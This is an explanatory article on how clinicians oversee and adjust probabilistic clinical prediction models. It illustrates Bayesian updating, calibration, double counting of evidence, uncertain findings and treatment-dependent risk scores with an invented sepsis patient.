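# Human Oversight of Probabilistic Clinical Models: How Clinicians Intervene on Predictions as New Information Arrives

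## Probabilistic clinical models and the ways a clinician can intervene

A probabilistic clinical model outputs a probability of a diagnosis or clinical event for one patient. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give the example of QRISK3, which British general practices use to estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease when discussing statins. Other models read scans, or search hospital records for signs that a patient is getting worse. The clinician who receives the probability normally still makes the decision. The US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2026), attached that condition when it cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device in April 2026. The device is an adjunct, and clinicians should not use its output alone to decide whether a patient has sepsis.

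A supervising clinician often has, or soon learns, information about the patient or the setting that the model lacked when it made its prediction. This information is called context here. An intervention is a clinician's deliberate change to the model's inputs, intermediate findings, assumptions or output, while treatment is the medical care that the patient receives. Whether interventions improve predictions and decisions is mostly an empirical question, but answering it requires a little probability theory, which can be introduced with the example of one patient.

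### What a probability of 20% means

Ruth, an invented patient, is 71 and had a bowel operation two days ago. Her temperature is 38.4 °C, her pulse is 112, and software that reads chest X-rays has marked hers as showing pneumonia. Her doctors suspect sepsis. The international guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) defines sepsis as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection. The hospital's model gives Ruth a 20% probability of sepsis.

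That figure describes a group. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that a model's estimate is the probability of the event among people with the same predictor values. The estimate for Ruth therefore implies that 20 of 100 patients whose recorded values match hers would have sepsis. It does not measure how severe the illness is, so 20% does not mean a mild case. The estimate also depends on how the developers defined sepsis when they labelled their training cases, which matters because sepsis lacks an objective gold standard, as Agard, Roman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*.

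Barreñada and colleagues reject the idea that Ruth has a risk of her own that a good enough model would find. She belongs to countless groups (women of 71, patients two days after bowel surgery, people with a pulse above 110), each with its own rate of sepsis, and the choice of predictors determines which group's rate the model estimates. This is the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (2014) illustrates it with the question of whether a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. The answer depends on which background variables the analyst selects.

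### Prior, posterior and likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability before one takes a piece of information into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Suppose that 10% of the patients whom Ruth's hospital assesses for suspected infection have sepsis. That is the prior. Her recorded findings move it to a posterior of 20%. What connects the two is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable a finding is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

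posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Ruth's prior odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11, and her posterior odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25, so her findings together have a likelihood ratio of 2.25. A neural network may never multiply prior odds by a likelihood ratio, but any change from one probability to another implies such a ratio. If another fact arrives, the 20% becomes the new prior.

Likelihood ratios can be calculated by counting test results in patients with and without a disease. Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, used records of 6,087 patients with a suspected clot in a deep leg vein, of whom 19% had one. A blood test called D-dimer was positive in 91% of the patients with a clot and 39% of those without, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 2.3. It raises the probability of a clot from 19% to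 35%, while a negative result lowers it to 3%. Several new blood tests for sepsis sort patients into risk bands, whose verbal labels can hide the likelihood ratios. Prescott and colleagues warn that these ratios differ from test to test.

### Calibration, and how firm the number is

A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the patients given a 20% probability of disease have it. Models are often miscalibrated. Riley and colleagues show a validation of a breast cancer model in which patients with a predicted recurrence risk of 20% had an actual risk between 25% and 45%. A model can also be well calibrated for a whole population but not for a subgroup, a danger that Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2020) connect with inequitable care in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare*. Ruth's model might be well calibrated for the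 hospital as a whole but still give probabilities that are too low for patients who have just had surgery.

Even a well-calibrated model's estimate for an individual patient is uncertain. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the algorithm, the handling of missing data, the definitions of the measurements, the hospital that supplied the patients and the random sample. They applied every model to the same 100 women. Average performance barely changed, but with 10,000 training patients per model, the central 95% of the estimates for each woman spanned 39 percentage points on average and 99 in the worst case. More data did little to narrow this spread, because most of it came from modelling choices and differences between settings.

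The clot study found something similar on a smaller scale, where one patient's estimated risk ranged from 3% to 37% across five modelling methods. That range somewhat overstates the disagreement, because the 3% came from a method with visibly poor calibration, while the two best-calibrated methods gave 36% and 37%. Still, another competent team could well have given Ruth 12% or 30%. This leaves room for a clinician to improve on the model, but it isn't evidence that the clinician's own estimate would be more reliable.

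### From probability to decision

The decision threshold is the probability above which a clinician or system acts, and it depends on the benefits and harms of acting. Let B be the benefit of immediate antibiotics to a patient who has sepsis, and H the harm to a patient who does not, through side effects, bacterial resistance and delay in finding the real cause. If a patient's probability of sepsis is p, treatment does more good than harm on average when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × H, so the threshold is H / (H + B). If B is three times H, the threshold is 25%. Suppose the system at Ruth's hospital uses that figure. Her probability of 20% falls just below it.

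The threshold can be very different when the stakes are different. Yusufujiang and colleagues used a 2% threshold for leg clots because a missed clot can kill. By the formula, this means counting a missed case as 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

Sepsis guidance works the same way, though without the algebra. The web edition of the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) advises antibiotics within an hour for anyone in possible septic shock, where the circulation is failing. For possible sepsis without shock, it suggests rapid investigation first, then antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists. Where infection is unlikely and there is no shock, it suggests holding off on antibiotics and watching the patient closely. The panel rates the evidence for all these time limits as of very low certainty. Two patients with the same probability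 of sepsis can receive different treatment because delay would do more harm to one of them. The guideline describes its categories in words, not numbers, so Ruth's 20% could count as "possible" or "unlikely" sepsis depending on how the other 80% divides among rival diagnoses.

The decision also depends on the patient's wishes. The three-hour advice is a conditional recommendation, which in the guideline's terms means that most patients would want the treatment but a substantial proportion would not. Riley and colleagues imagine two men with the same estimated prostate cancer risk of 0.5% and an uncertainty interval that extends up to 10%. A man of 85 with several other illnesses might reasonably decline a biopsy, while a healthy man of 40 might just as reasonably want more tests.

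### Five interventions

Ruth's clinician can intervene in five ways. Each row of the table starts afresh from the original 20% and the 25% threshold.

| Intervention | With Ruth | Probability of sepsis | Model's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a missing fact | Her daughter describes violent shivering overnight, and the clinician enters it. | Rises to 43% | Changes |
| Correcting a finding | The clinician looks at the X-ray and sees no pneumonia, so she reverses the software's reading. | Falls to 9% | Changes |
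| Changing an assumption | A recent audit found sepsis in 20% of assessed patients on this ward, so the clinician raises the baseline from 10%. | Rises to 36% | Changes |
| Changing the threshold | Ruth's weak heart would tolerate delay badly, so the clinician lowers the threshold to 10% and treats. | Stays at 20% | Bypassed |
| Overriding the output | Ruth's skin is mottled and she is confused, so the clinician gives antibiotics whatever the screen shows. | Stays at 20% | Bypassed |

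Ruth and the likelihood ratios behind the table are invented. Shivering has a ratio of 3, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.75. Correcting the X-ray replaces the factor of 2 for pneumonia with 0.8 for its absence, which lowers the odds from 0.25 to 0.10. The new baseline changes the prior odds from 1/9 to 1/4, and multiplying by the same 2.25 from her findings gives odds of about 0.56.

Not every model allows every intervention in the table. A model can account for the shivering only if it has a variable for it. Otherwise the clinician must do the multiplication in her head and act on the result, which means overriding the model for a good reason. Correcting the X-ray reading requires a model that exposes its intermediate findings, as concept bottleneck models do. Changing the baseline raises a different problem because it affects every patient on the ward, not only Ruth. In *Supplement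 to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend that frontline clinicians flag a model that systematically over- or underpredicts, and that a hospital committee monitor its calibration.

An override is the bluntest of the five interventions and requires no software support. It also changes and records the least. The model will produce the same 20% the next time it runs on the same record, and the override doesn't show why the clinician chose it. A clinician who gives antibiotics at 20% may believe the true risk is 40%, or she may accept the 20% and think the treatment threshold is too high. Anyone who later studies the hospital's overrides will struggle to distinguish these two reasons.

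### Why a model may lack context

Clinicians do not order every test and patients miss visits, so clinical data are full of gaps, as Chen and colleagues note. These gaps are not random. Finlayson and colleagues cite an analysis in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the order mattered more in a predictive model than the result. The predictions of such a model therefore partly reflect doctors' suspicions. If a hospital starts ordering the same test routinely for everyone, risk scores can rise even though no patient is sicker.

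Developers sometimes include the clinician's suspicion as an explicit predictor. One of the six predictors in the clot study was the clinician's judgement that another diagnosis was at least as likely. Clinicians made that judgement in 20% of patients with a clot and 55% of those without, a likelihood ratio of 0.36. The model already lowers the risk for these patients, so a clinician who lowers it again for the same reason counts the same judgement twice.

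The second cause is delay. Agard and colleagues describe a patient in intensive care with a temperature of 39.1 °C and a raised lactate, a sign that tissues may be short of oxygen. The results for white cell count, blood cultures and C-reactive protein are not yet back from the laboratory. A model must either handle the missing values or wait for them. Meanwhile, the doctor at the bedside can see how drowsy the patient is. Results can also arrive without the fact that explains them. For example, steroid treatment raises the white cell count much as infection does.

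Third, the patient may be unlike those on whom the model was trained. Finlayson and colleagues report on an algorithm for predicting outcomes in rheumatoid arthritis that scored 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking of patients. Disease rates and definitions also differ between hospitals. After US authorities introduced new billing codes for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately. The meaning of Ruth's 20% would depend on whether the model was trained before or after that change.

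### Automation bias and deferral

Clinicians may not use the context they have. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence or one's own better judgement. Ruth's clinician would show it if she noticed the mottled skin and confusion but waited because the screen showed 20%. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) associates the bias particularly with time pressure and heavy workload, the conditions in which hospitals most want the software.

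In deferral, the model passes a case or finding to a human instead of predicting it. Barreñada and colleagues suggest a simple rule under which a model gives no estimate unless its training data contain the equivalent of at least ten similar patients. If Ruth failed that test, her doctors would see a blank instead of the 20%. The rule catches only uncertainty from limited data, so it would miss the shivering, which nobody recorded.

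### The kinds of evidence

Probability theory shows how far a given fact should move a prediction if the assumptions hold, but not whether clinicians supply true facts. Simulations replace a model's wrong findings with correct ones and measure the improvement. If the simulated expert never errs, the result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. In experiments with people, clinicians work through cases whose answers the researchers know, so the researchers can count both the errors clinicians catch and the errors they introduce. However, no patient depends on the outcome, and the experimenters decide how often the model is wrong. Observational studies in hospitals cover real alerts, workloads and patient outcomes, but causes are hardest to separate in these studies because a hospital that installs a model usually retrains its staff and changes its routines in the same months.

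## How new information should change a prediction

Ruth's probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Suppose that the laboratory now reports a raised lactate, and that a raised lactate is four times as common in patients with sepsis as in patients without it. Her odds become 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%. Then her daughter describes the violent shivering, which has a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds rise to 3 and the probability to 75%. The order of the two findings makes no difference, because 4 × 3 = 3 × 4.

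The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. With S for sepsis, F for a finding and a vertical bar for "given", the theorem is:

P(S | F) = P(F | S) × P(S) / P(F)

The same equation holds for the absence of sepsis. Dividing one equation by the other removes P(F), the overall frequency of the finding, and shows that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. A clinician therefore also needs to know how often the finding occurs without the disease. Agard and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an intensive care unit in which 15% of patients have sepsis on admission and 70% of patients with sepsis have a fever. How much a fever changes the probability of sepsis depends on how many of the other patients have one. If 35% of them do, the likelihood ratio is 2 and a fever raises the probability from 15% to 26%. If 70% do, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 15%.

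A likelihood ratio of 4 moves Ruth from 20% to 50%, but it would move a patient at 1% only to 4%. Whether a new fact changes treatment also depends on how far the patient's probability is from the decision threshold. A ratio of 1.33 would bring Ruth to her hospital's 25% threshold, so even weak evidence could change her treatment.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Multiplying by 3 after multiplying by 4 is correct only if the factor of 3 still applies to patients who already have a raised lactate. Statisticians call this conditional independence, which means that once we know whether the patient has the disease, one finding gives no further information about the other.

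Suppose that instead of hearing about the shivering, the clinician presses Ruth's fingertip and sees the colour return slowly. Slow refill occurs in 45% of patients with sepsis and 15% of those without, so on its own it also has a ratio of 3. But slow refill and raised lactate are both signs of poor circulation, and they tend to occur together whatever the cause. Among patients with a raised lactate, say, slow refill occurs in 66% of those with sepsis and 55% of those without. The ratio for Ruth is therefore 66/55, or 1.2, which makes her probability of sepsis about 55%. A clinician who used a ratio of 3 would wrongly arrive at 75%.

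The ratio of 1.2 is hard to find because many studies evaluate each test in isolation. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* describes the simplest way to handle the missing data, which is to assume conditional independence, and calls that a strong assumption. Repeating a test raises the same problem. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that even a weak test gives an accurate diagnosis after enough repetitions, if the repetitions are conditionally independent. Five independent results, each with a ratio of 4, would raise Ruth's probability from 20% to 99.6%. But if her lactate is high only because her liver clears it slowly, all five results will be high, and the last four will add almost nothing.

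Double counting can also happen between a clinician and a model. If the model has already used the lactate to reach 50%, and the clinician sees the same lactate and adjusts for it again, she ends at 80%. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, looked for this error in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. They compared the probabilities a radiologist gave for the same patient's chest X-ray with and without an AI prediction. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they also treated its prediction as independent of what they had seen themselves, although both came from the same image. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists when judged against the pooled opinion of five specialists, but seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance.

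In the mathematical analysis by Agarwal and colleagues, a radiologist who only underweights the AI still benefits from it, but one who ignores the overlap between its information and her own can end up with a worse judgement than she had before. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, explain how accurate advice can do harm. The net benefit of the advice is the value of what it adds to the clinician's own information, minus the loss from combining the two badly. When the overlap is large, the advice adds little and the clinician double counts a lot of information. When the overlap is moderate, a weak AI makes decisions worse and a stronger one improves them.

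That model assumes a clinician who always ignores the overlap and never learns. Under a similar assumption, *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) finds that where a weak, redundant AI does harm, people can do better by trusting it less than its accuracy warrants, because they then give less weight to the information they count twice. The radiologists' two errors may have partly cancelled out. If so, training them to give the AI its full weight without teaching them about the overlap could make some of their decisions worse.

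### How a Bayesian network represents dependence

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables with conditional probabilities, which updates every variable when one is observed. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of its parents, the variables with arrows pointing to it. Developers take the graph and the tables from experts, from data or from both. Multiplying the tables together gives the probability of any complete description of a patient. For Ruth's two signs of poor circulation, the product is:

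P(sepsis, lactate, refill) = P(sepsis) × P(lactate | sepsis) × P(refill | sepsis, lactate)

The last factor contains the 66% and the 55%. Removing the arrow from lactate to refill would assume that the two are independent given sepsis. The factor would then shrink to P(refill | sepsis), which contains only the 45% and the 15%, and the network would give 75% instead of 55%.

Developers can also add a variable for the shared cause, here poor circulation, with arrows to both signs. This is often more natural when several findings overlap. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* describes a patient whose knee pain, swelling and redness are all aspects of one inflamed joint. Merging them into a single finding would be a mistake, because a slipped disc in the lower back can cause knee pain without swelling or redness.

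When a result is missing, the network adds up the probabilities over all the values the result might have. In Agard and colleagues' example of a feverish patient, the network gives an estimate from the temperature and lactate alone, then revises it when the C-reactive protein result arrives an hour later. The calculation treats an outstanding result as uninformative, which isn't quite right if the doctor ordered the test because she was worried.

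A network can also represent context that has no likelihood ratio of its own but changes the ratio of another finding. Suppose Ruth's white cell count is high. Among patients not taking steroids, a high count occurs in 80% of those with sepsis and 20% of those without, a ratio of 4. Among patients taking steroids, it occurs in 90% of those with sepsis and 75% of those without, a ratio of 1.2. If the clinician now enters that Ruth takes steroids for her joints, her probability of sepsis falls from 50% to 23%. In this example, steroids do not make sepsis more or less likely. They make a high count weaker evidence of sepsis, and only a model with an arrow from steroids to white cell count can make that correction.

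### Carrying a belief forward in time

A patient's condition may change between noon and six o'clock, so the noon posterior needs adjusting before it can serve as the prior at six. A dynamic Bayesian network makes this adjustment by repeating the same variables at each time step, with arrows from one step to the next. Suppose that a patient with sepsis has a 95% chance of still having it six hours later, and a patient without it has a 3% chance of developing it. Ruth's 20% at noon then becomes 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.03, or about 21%, before anyone examines her again. A new finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise that to 52%.

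Agard and colleagues describe a patient who is coming off a ventilator after pneumonia. Within a few hours his lactate rises from 1.8 to 3.2 and his pulse from 92 to 110, his blood pressure drops, and he becomes slightly confused, but he still has no fever. Unlike a static network, which would assess the later values in isolation, a dynamic network also uses the change from the earlier ones.

Hourly readings make it easy to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a fast pulse has a likelihood ratio of 2, and Ruth's pulse is fast all afternoon. If the network treats six hourly readings as independent evidence, it multiplies her odds by 64 and raises her probability from 20% to 94%, although all six readings reflect the same sustained fast pulse. The network needs an arrow from each pulse reading to the next, so that each reading counts only for what the previous one did not predict.

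It is less clear how much accuracy the time dimension adds. Agard and colleagues cite a dynamic network, tested on 741 emergency patients in 2012, whose score for ranking patients rose from 0.91 three hours after admission to 0.94 after 24 hours. But that study defined sepsis partly by temperature, pulse, breathing and white cell count, and the network used the same measurements as predictors, so some of its accuracy came from the definition. The rise also reflects a longer period of observation, which might have helped a static model too.

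### When the clinician is only 70% sure

Every finding so far has been definitely present. In the next example, Ruth's probability of sepsis starts again at 20%, but her clinician examines her at night under a dim lamp and is 70% sure that her skin is mottled. Mottling occurs in 80% of patients with sepsis and 20% of patients without it. Ruth's probability would rise to 50% if mottling were certainly present and fall to about 6% if it were certainly absent. How should the model update her probability when the clinician is 70% sure?

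There are two standard answers. Jeffrey's rule, after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, takes 70% as the final belief in the finding and averages the two outcomes with that weight:

0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 5.9% ≈ 37%

Pearl's method of virtual evidence, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, treats 7 to 3 as a likelihood ratio, meaning that what the clinician saw is 7/3 times as probable if the skin is mottled as if it isn't. The method adds a variable to the network for her impression, with an arrow from mottling to it. The impression has a relative weight of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 in patients with sepsis and 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 in patients without it. The likelihood ratio for sepsis is therefore 0.62/0.38, or 1.63, which raises Ruth's probability of sepsis to 29%.

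| Meaning of "70%" | The question it answers | Belief in mottling afterwards | Probability of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final belief (Jeffrey's rule) | All things considered, how probable is it that her skin is mottled? | 70% | 37% |
| Strength of the evidence (virtual evidence) | How much better does mottling explain what you saw than normal skin does? | 52% | 29% |

The third column explains the difference. Before the clinician looked, the network's probability of mottling was 32%, based on Ruth's 20% chance of sepsis and the two frequencies. Virtual evidence combines the 7 to 3 ratio with this 32%, giving 52%. To reach 70%, the clinician's glimpse would have to favour mottling by about 5 to 1.

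Both answers put Ruth above her hospital's threshold of 25%, but with a rare disease the difference between them can easily change the treatment. In *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, Jacobs (2018) describes a disease with a prior probability of 1% and a test that is positive in 90% of patients with the disease and 5% of those without. For someone who is 80% sure that the test was positive, Jeffrey's rule gives a 12% probability of disease and Pearl's method gives 3%. Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct an existing belief and Pearl's method to add further evidence, but admits that this guidance is vague.

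Munk, Mead and Wood (2022) are more definite in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, where they propose taking the statement literally. "The probability that her skin is mottled is 70%" gives a distribution, so they would apply Jeffrey's rule. "This appearance is twice as likely with mottling as without" gives a likelihood, so they would use virtual evidence. In their experiments, reading one kind of statement as the other led to very different results.

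Their account also shows that Jeffrey's rule requires whatever made the clinician 70% sure of the mottling to bear on sepsis only through the mottling. Bedside judgement could easily violate this condition. If she leaned towards mottling partly because Ruth looked desperately ill, the 70% already includes her suspicion of sepsis, and the model would count Ruth's general appearance as if it were information about her skin.

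The two rules also treat a second opinion differently. Suppose a colleague looks at Ruth's skin and puts the probability of mottling at 40%. Under Jeffrey's rule, the latest figure replaces the earlier one, so Ruth's prediction ends at 24% if the colleague enters his number last and 37% if he enters it first. Virtual evidence multiplies 7 to 3 by 4 to 6 and gives about 25% in either order. That consistency is an advantage only if he meant 4 to 6 as a likelihood ratio. If he started from the network's 32% and moved up to 40%, he saw slight evidence for mottling, but the software would record it as evidence against. The multiplication also assumes that the two impressions are independent, which is doubtful because both doctors looked at the same skin under the same lamp.

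Software has not always made the choice clear. In *An explication of uncertain evidence in Bayesian networks*, Ben Mrad, Delcroix and colleagues (2015) compared programs as they stood in April 2014. Nine accepted evidence as a likelihood, and four of those called it "soft evidence" in the program or its manual. Other researchers use that term for a final probability that later findings cannot change. Ben Mrad and colleagues say this confusion led to some of the debate about whether the order of evidence should matter.

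Such a mistake could occur with the ward audit, whose 20% baseline raised Ruth's probability to 36%. If the clinician typed that 20% into a field meant for a final belief about Ruth, the model would discard her pulse, temperature and X-ray and display 20%. Nothing on the screen would look wrong, because the original prediction was also 20%.

Theory does not settle which rule a hospital should use. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) associates Pearl's rule with a probability for one individual and Jeffrey's with one for a population, but offers no definitive account of when to apply each. A field labelled "confidence: 70%" leaves the choice of rule to whoever wrote the code. To avoid this, the interface can present one of the questions in the table. The question about final belief is probably easier for a clinician to answer, and software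 can convert her 70% into a ratio of 5 to 1 by dividing the odds at 70% by the odds at the network's 32%. The conversion is valid only if she also started from roughly 32%.

### Observing a temperature and changing it

Suppose a nurse gives Ruth paracetamol for her fever, and an hour later her temperature has fallen from 38.4 °C to 37.2 °C. Say the fever contributed a factor of 1.5 to her original likelihood ratio, and a normal temperature would contribute 0.6. A model that replaces the old reading with the new one will reduce her probability of sepsis from 20% to 9%. But paracetamol lowers temperature without treating an infection, so the probability should have stayed about the same.

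Pearl's distinction between conditioning on a variable and setting it explains the error. Conditioning on a normal temperature means considering only the patients whose temperature is normal. Sepsis is less common among these patients because it often causes fever. If we instead set the temperature, we force it to be normal from outside, whatever it would otherwise have been. Pearl writes this as do(temperature = normal) and computes it by deleting every arrow that points to temperature before updating the network. Without the arrow from sepsis, the temperature carries no information about sepsis, so P(sepsis | do(temperature = normal)) equals P(sepsis).

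Paracetamol doesn't fully determine a patient's temperature, so a practical network would include the drug as a variable, with an arrow to temperature. A normal reading would then be good evidence against infection in a patient who hadn't taken paracetamol, but almost no evidence in one who had. If the model has no such variable, the clinician can enter the last temperature measured before the patient took the drug.

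Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, use much the same method for blood pressure. They consider a patient with a systolic pressure of 140 who starts a drug and returns with 130. They start with a cardiovascular risk model that already includes the drug's full benefit, taken from trials. If the doctor enters both the drug and the new pressure, the model counts that benefit twice and underestimates the risk. They therefore keep using 140, the pressure before treatment. In the records of 4 million British patients, this removed the inconsistency between visits without making the model worse at ranking patients by risk. The method assumes that the pressure would have stayed at 140 without the drug, which becomes less plausible as the years pass, while the same assumption about a fever might hold for a few hours.

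Conditioning on a treatment and setting it can change the predicted risk in opposite directions. Sperrin and colleagues note that in an ordinary prediction model, taking blood pressure tablets often appears to raise the risk of heart disease, although the tablets lower it. People who take them tend to have had high blood pressure, so the prescription is a marker of risk. A clinician who ticked "on treatment" to see what the tablets would do for a patient could therefore see the predicted risk rise.

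### The treatment that a risk score assumes

The probability that Ruth has sepsis now does not depend on what her doctors do next, but the probability that she will die or need intensive care does. A model trained on hospital records learns what happened to similar patients under the treatment they received. In symbols, with x for a patient's recorded values and a for each possible treatment, the model estimates:

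P(death | x) = Σ P(death | x, a) × P(a | x)

The last factor is how the hospitals that supplied the data usually treated such patients. Suppose 98% of patients like this one receive a certain treatment and 0.6% of them die, while 20% of the rest die. The model's predicted risk of death is then about 1%. A doctor who withholds the treatment because of that prediction has misread it, since the risk is low largely because doctors give the treatment.

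*Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions* (2015) had already shown with simulated patients that a score learned this way underestimates the risk of the conditions that clinicians treat. In *Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (2022), Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues recall a well-known case in which a model gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they had asthma. The patients with asthma were at lower risk because they had received more aggressive and effective care, not because asthma protects against pneumonia.

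Loreaux and colleagues proposed showing clinicians the treatments that a risk score assumes. They trained a neural network on the first 24 hours of 18,335 intensive care stays to predict 13 common treatments as well as the risk of death. Two of the patients were men in their early eighties who had just had heart bypass surgery, and both had risk scores in the lowest tenth. The network forecast diuretics for one man. For the other, it forecast a transfusion, intravenous fluids and drugs to support his blood pressure, and his recovery was in fact more complicated. A doctor who saw these forecasts would know that the second man's low risk probably depended on a good deal of treatment.

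The forecasts varied in quality, with a ranking score of 0.90 for antibiotics and 0.63 for ventilation, and the researchers had not yet tested the display with clinicians. The display shows that the man will probably receive a transfusion, but it omits his risk of dying without one, which a doctor would want to know. Researchers can't estimate that risk directly from the records, because patients who went without a transfusion usually did so for a reason, such as being less ill or too close to death.

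*Prediction meets causal inference* (2020) argues that a model meant to inform a decision about starting treatment should estimate the risk if the patient were never treated. Ideally, developers would estimate this risk from untreated patients, but *Predicting disease progression under a “treatment-naive” counterfactual scenario* points out that such patients are scarce wherever doctors treat according to risk. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) identifies two broad alternatives: adding treatment effects from trials to a prediction model, or estimating the effects from observational records. The second requires records of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. *Artificial intelligence in central nervous system autoimmune diseases*, an October 2026 review, reports that most available models in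 its field still estimate prognosis under the care that patients happened to receive.

Accuracy checks may miss the resulting harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has been giving palliative radiotherapy to everyone with a certain end-stage cancer and decides to restrict it to patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst predictions, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. They now die sooner, as the model predicted, and the survival gap between the two groups widens. The model's performance therefore improves on the usual measure of how well it ranks patients.

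Their proof covers a simplified setting with two groups of patients and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical example. If a hospital refuses an artificial lung to patients with a predicted survival below 10%, and the model places stem-cell transplant recipients in that group, their survival may fall further. The hospital would also not see whether later improvements in the machine helped these patients, because none of them would receive it.

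van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that good calibration is no safeguard. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatment, then outcomes at each level of predicted risk have stayed the same, and in their setting this means that the model has changed nothing for patients. A useful model that led doctors to treat high-risk patients more effectively would start to overpredict, and a hospital that monitored only accuracy might withdraw it.

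Some new information changes a patient's risk without indicating how ill he is, so a clinician can't use a likelihood ratio to account for it. If the second bypass patient refuses transfusions, for example, his risk of death is no longer the one on the screen. His doctor needs a model that estimates the risk without a transfusion. If the hospital has none, she has to set the score aside and judge the risk herself.

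## When a clinician's judgement adds to what the model knows

Ruth's clinician can see that her skin is mottled, which the hospital's model has no data on. Even so, seventy years of research on experts and formulas suggests that the clinician's judgement often won't improve on the model's 20%. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts with simple formulas at predicting outcomes such as which psychiatric patients would recover and which parolees would reoffend. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of the studies, although the experts often knew more about each person.

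*When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of recent experiments, found that people working with an AI system still did worse on average than the better of the two would have done alone. Some people followed the AI too readily, while others ignored its good advice.

### Broken legs

Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should disregard the formula. The broken leg is easy to verify and makes it almost certain that he won't go, but it is so rare that no formula would include it.

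Bedside impressions seldom meet that standard. Skin that looks mottled under a dim lamp may be normal, and some patients with mottled skin do not have sepsis. In 1989 Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, warned that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones.

A clinician can make this mistake even when her extra information is real. Imagine 100 patients whose recorded values all match Ruth's. The model gives each a 20% probability of sepsis, and 20 of them have it. A clinician examines all 100 and suspects sepsis in 30.

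| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician suspects sepsis | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Clinician does not suspect it | 8 | 62 | 70 |

The clinician's suspicion is clearly informative, because 40% of the patients she suspects have sepsis, compared with 11% of the others. This is true even though she is right about 74 patients, while someone who had to answer yes or no from the model alone would answer no every time and be right about 80.

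Whether she does harm by acting on it depends on how much antibiotics help patients with sepsis and harm those without it. At Ruth's hospital, the benefit to a patient with sepsis is three times the harm to a patient without it. Treating the 30 suspected patients brings 12 × 3 = 36 units of benefit and 18 of harm, a net gain of 18. With the model alone, all 100 would fall below the 25% threshold and go untreated. If the benefit and harm per patient were equal, treating the 30 would produce a net loss of 6. The model would score better in both cases in a study that only counted right and wrong answers.

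### Patients whom no available model can tell apart

A clinician can therefore add to a model without being more accurate than it. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, offer a way to test for this. The first step is to choose a class of predictors that the hospital could realistically use, such as all small decision trees. The second is to sort patients into groups within which none of those predictors is much use. With X for a patient's recorded values and Y for the outcome (1 if the patient has the disease, 0 if not), a group qualifies if

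|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α for every predictor f in the class,

where α is a small number and the covariance, Cov, measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. The predictors may be very good at telling one group from another. Inside a group, however, they do not give noticeably higher probabilities to the patients who turn out to have the disease.

The third step is to calculate the covariance between the clinician's judgement and the outcome within each group. The 100 patients who resemble Ruth form one group, because any predictor must give identical records the same probability. In 12% of these patients, the clinician suspected sepsis and was right. If her suspicions had been unrelated to sepsis, the expected figure would have been 30% × 20% = 6%. The covariance is the difference, 0.06.

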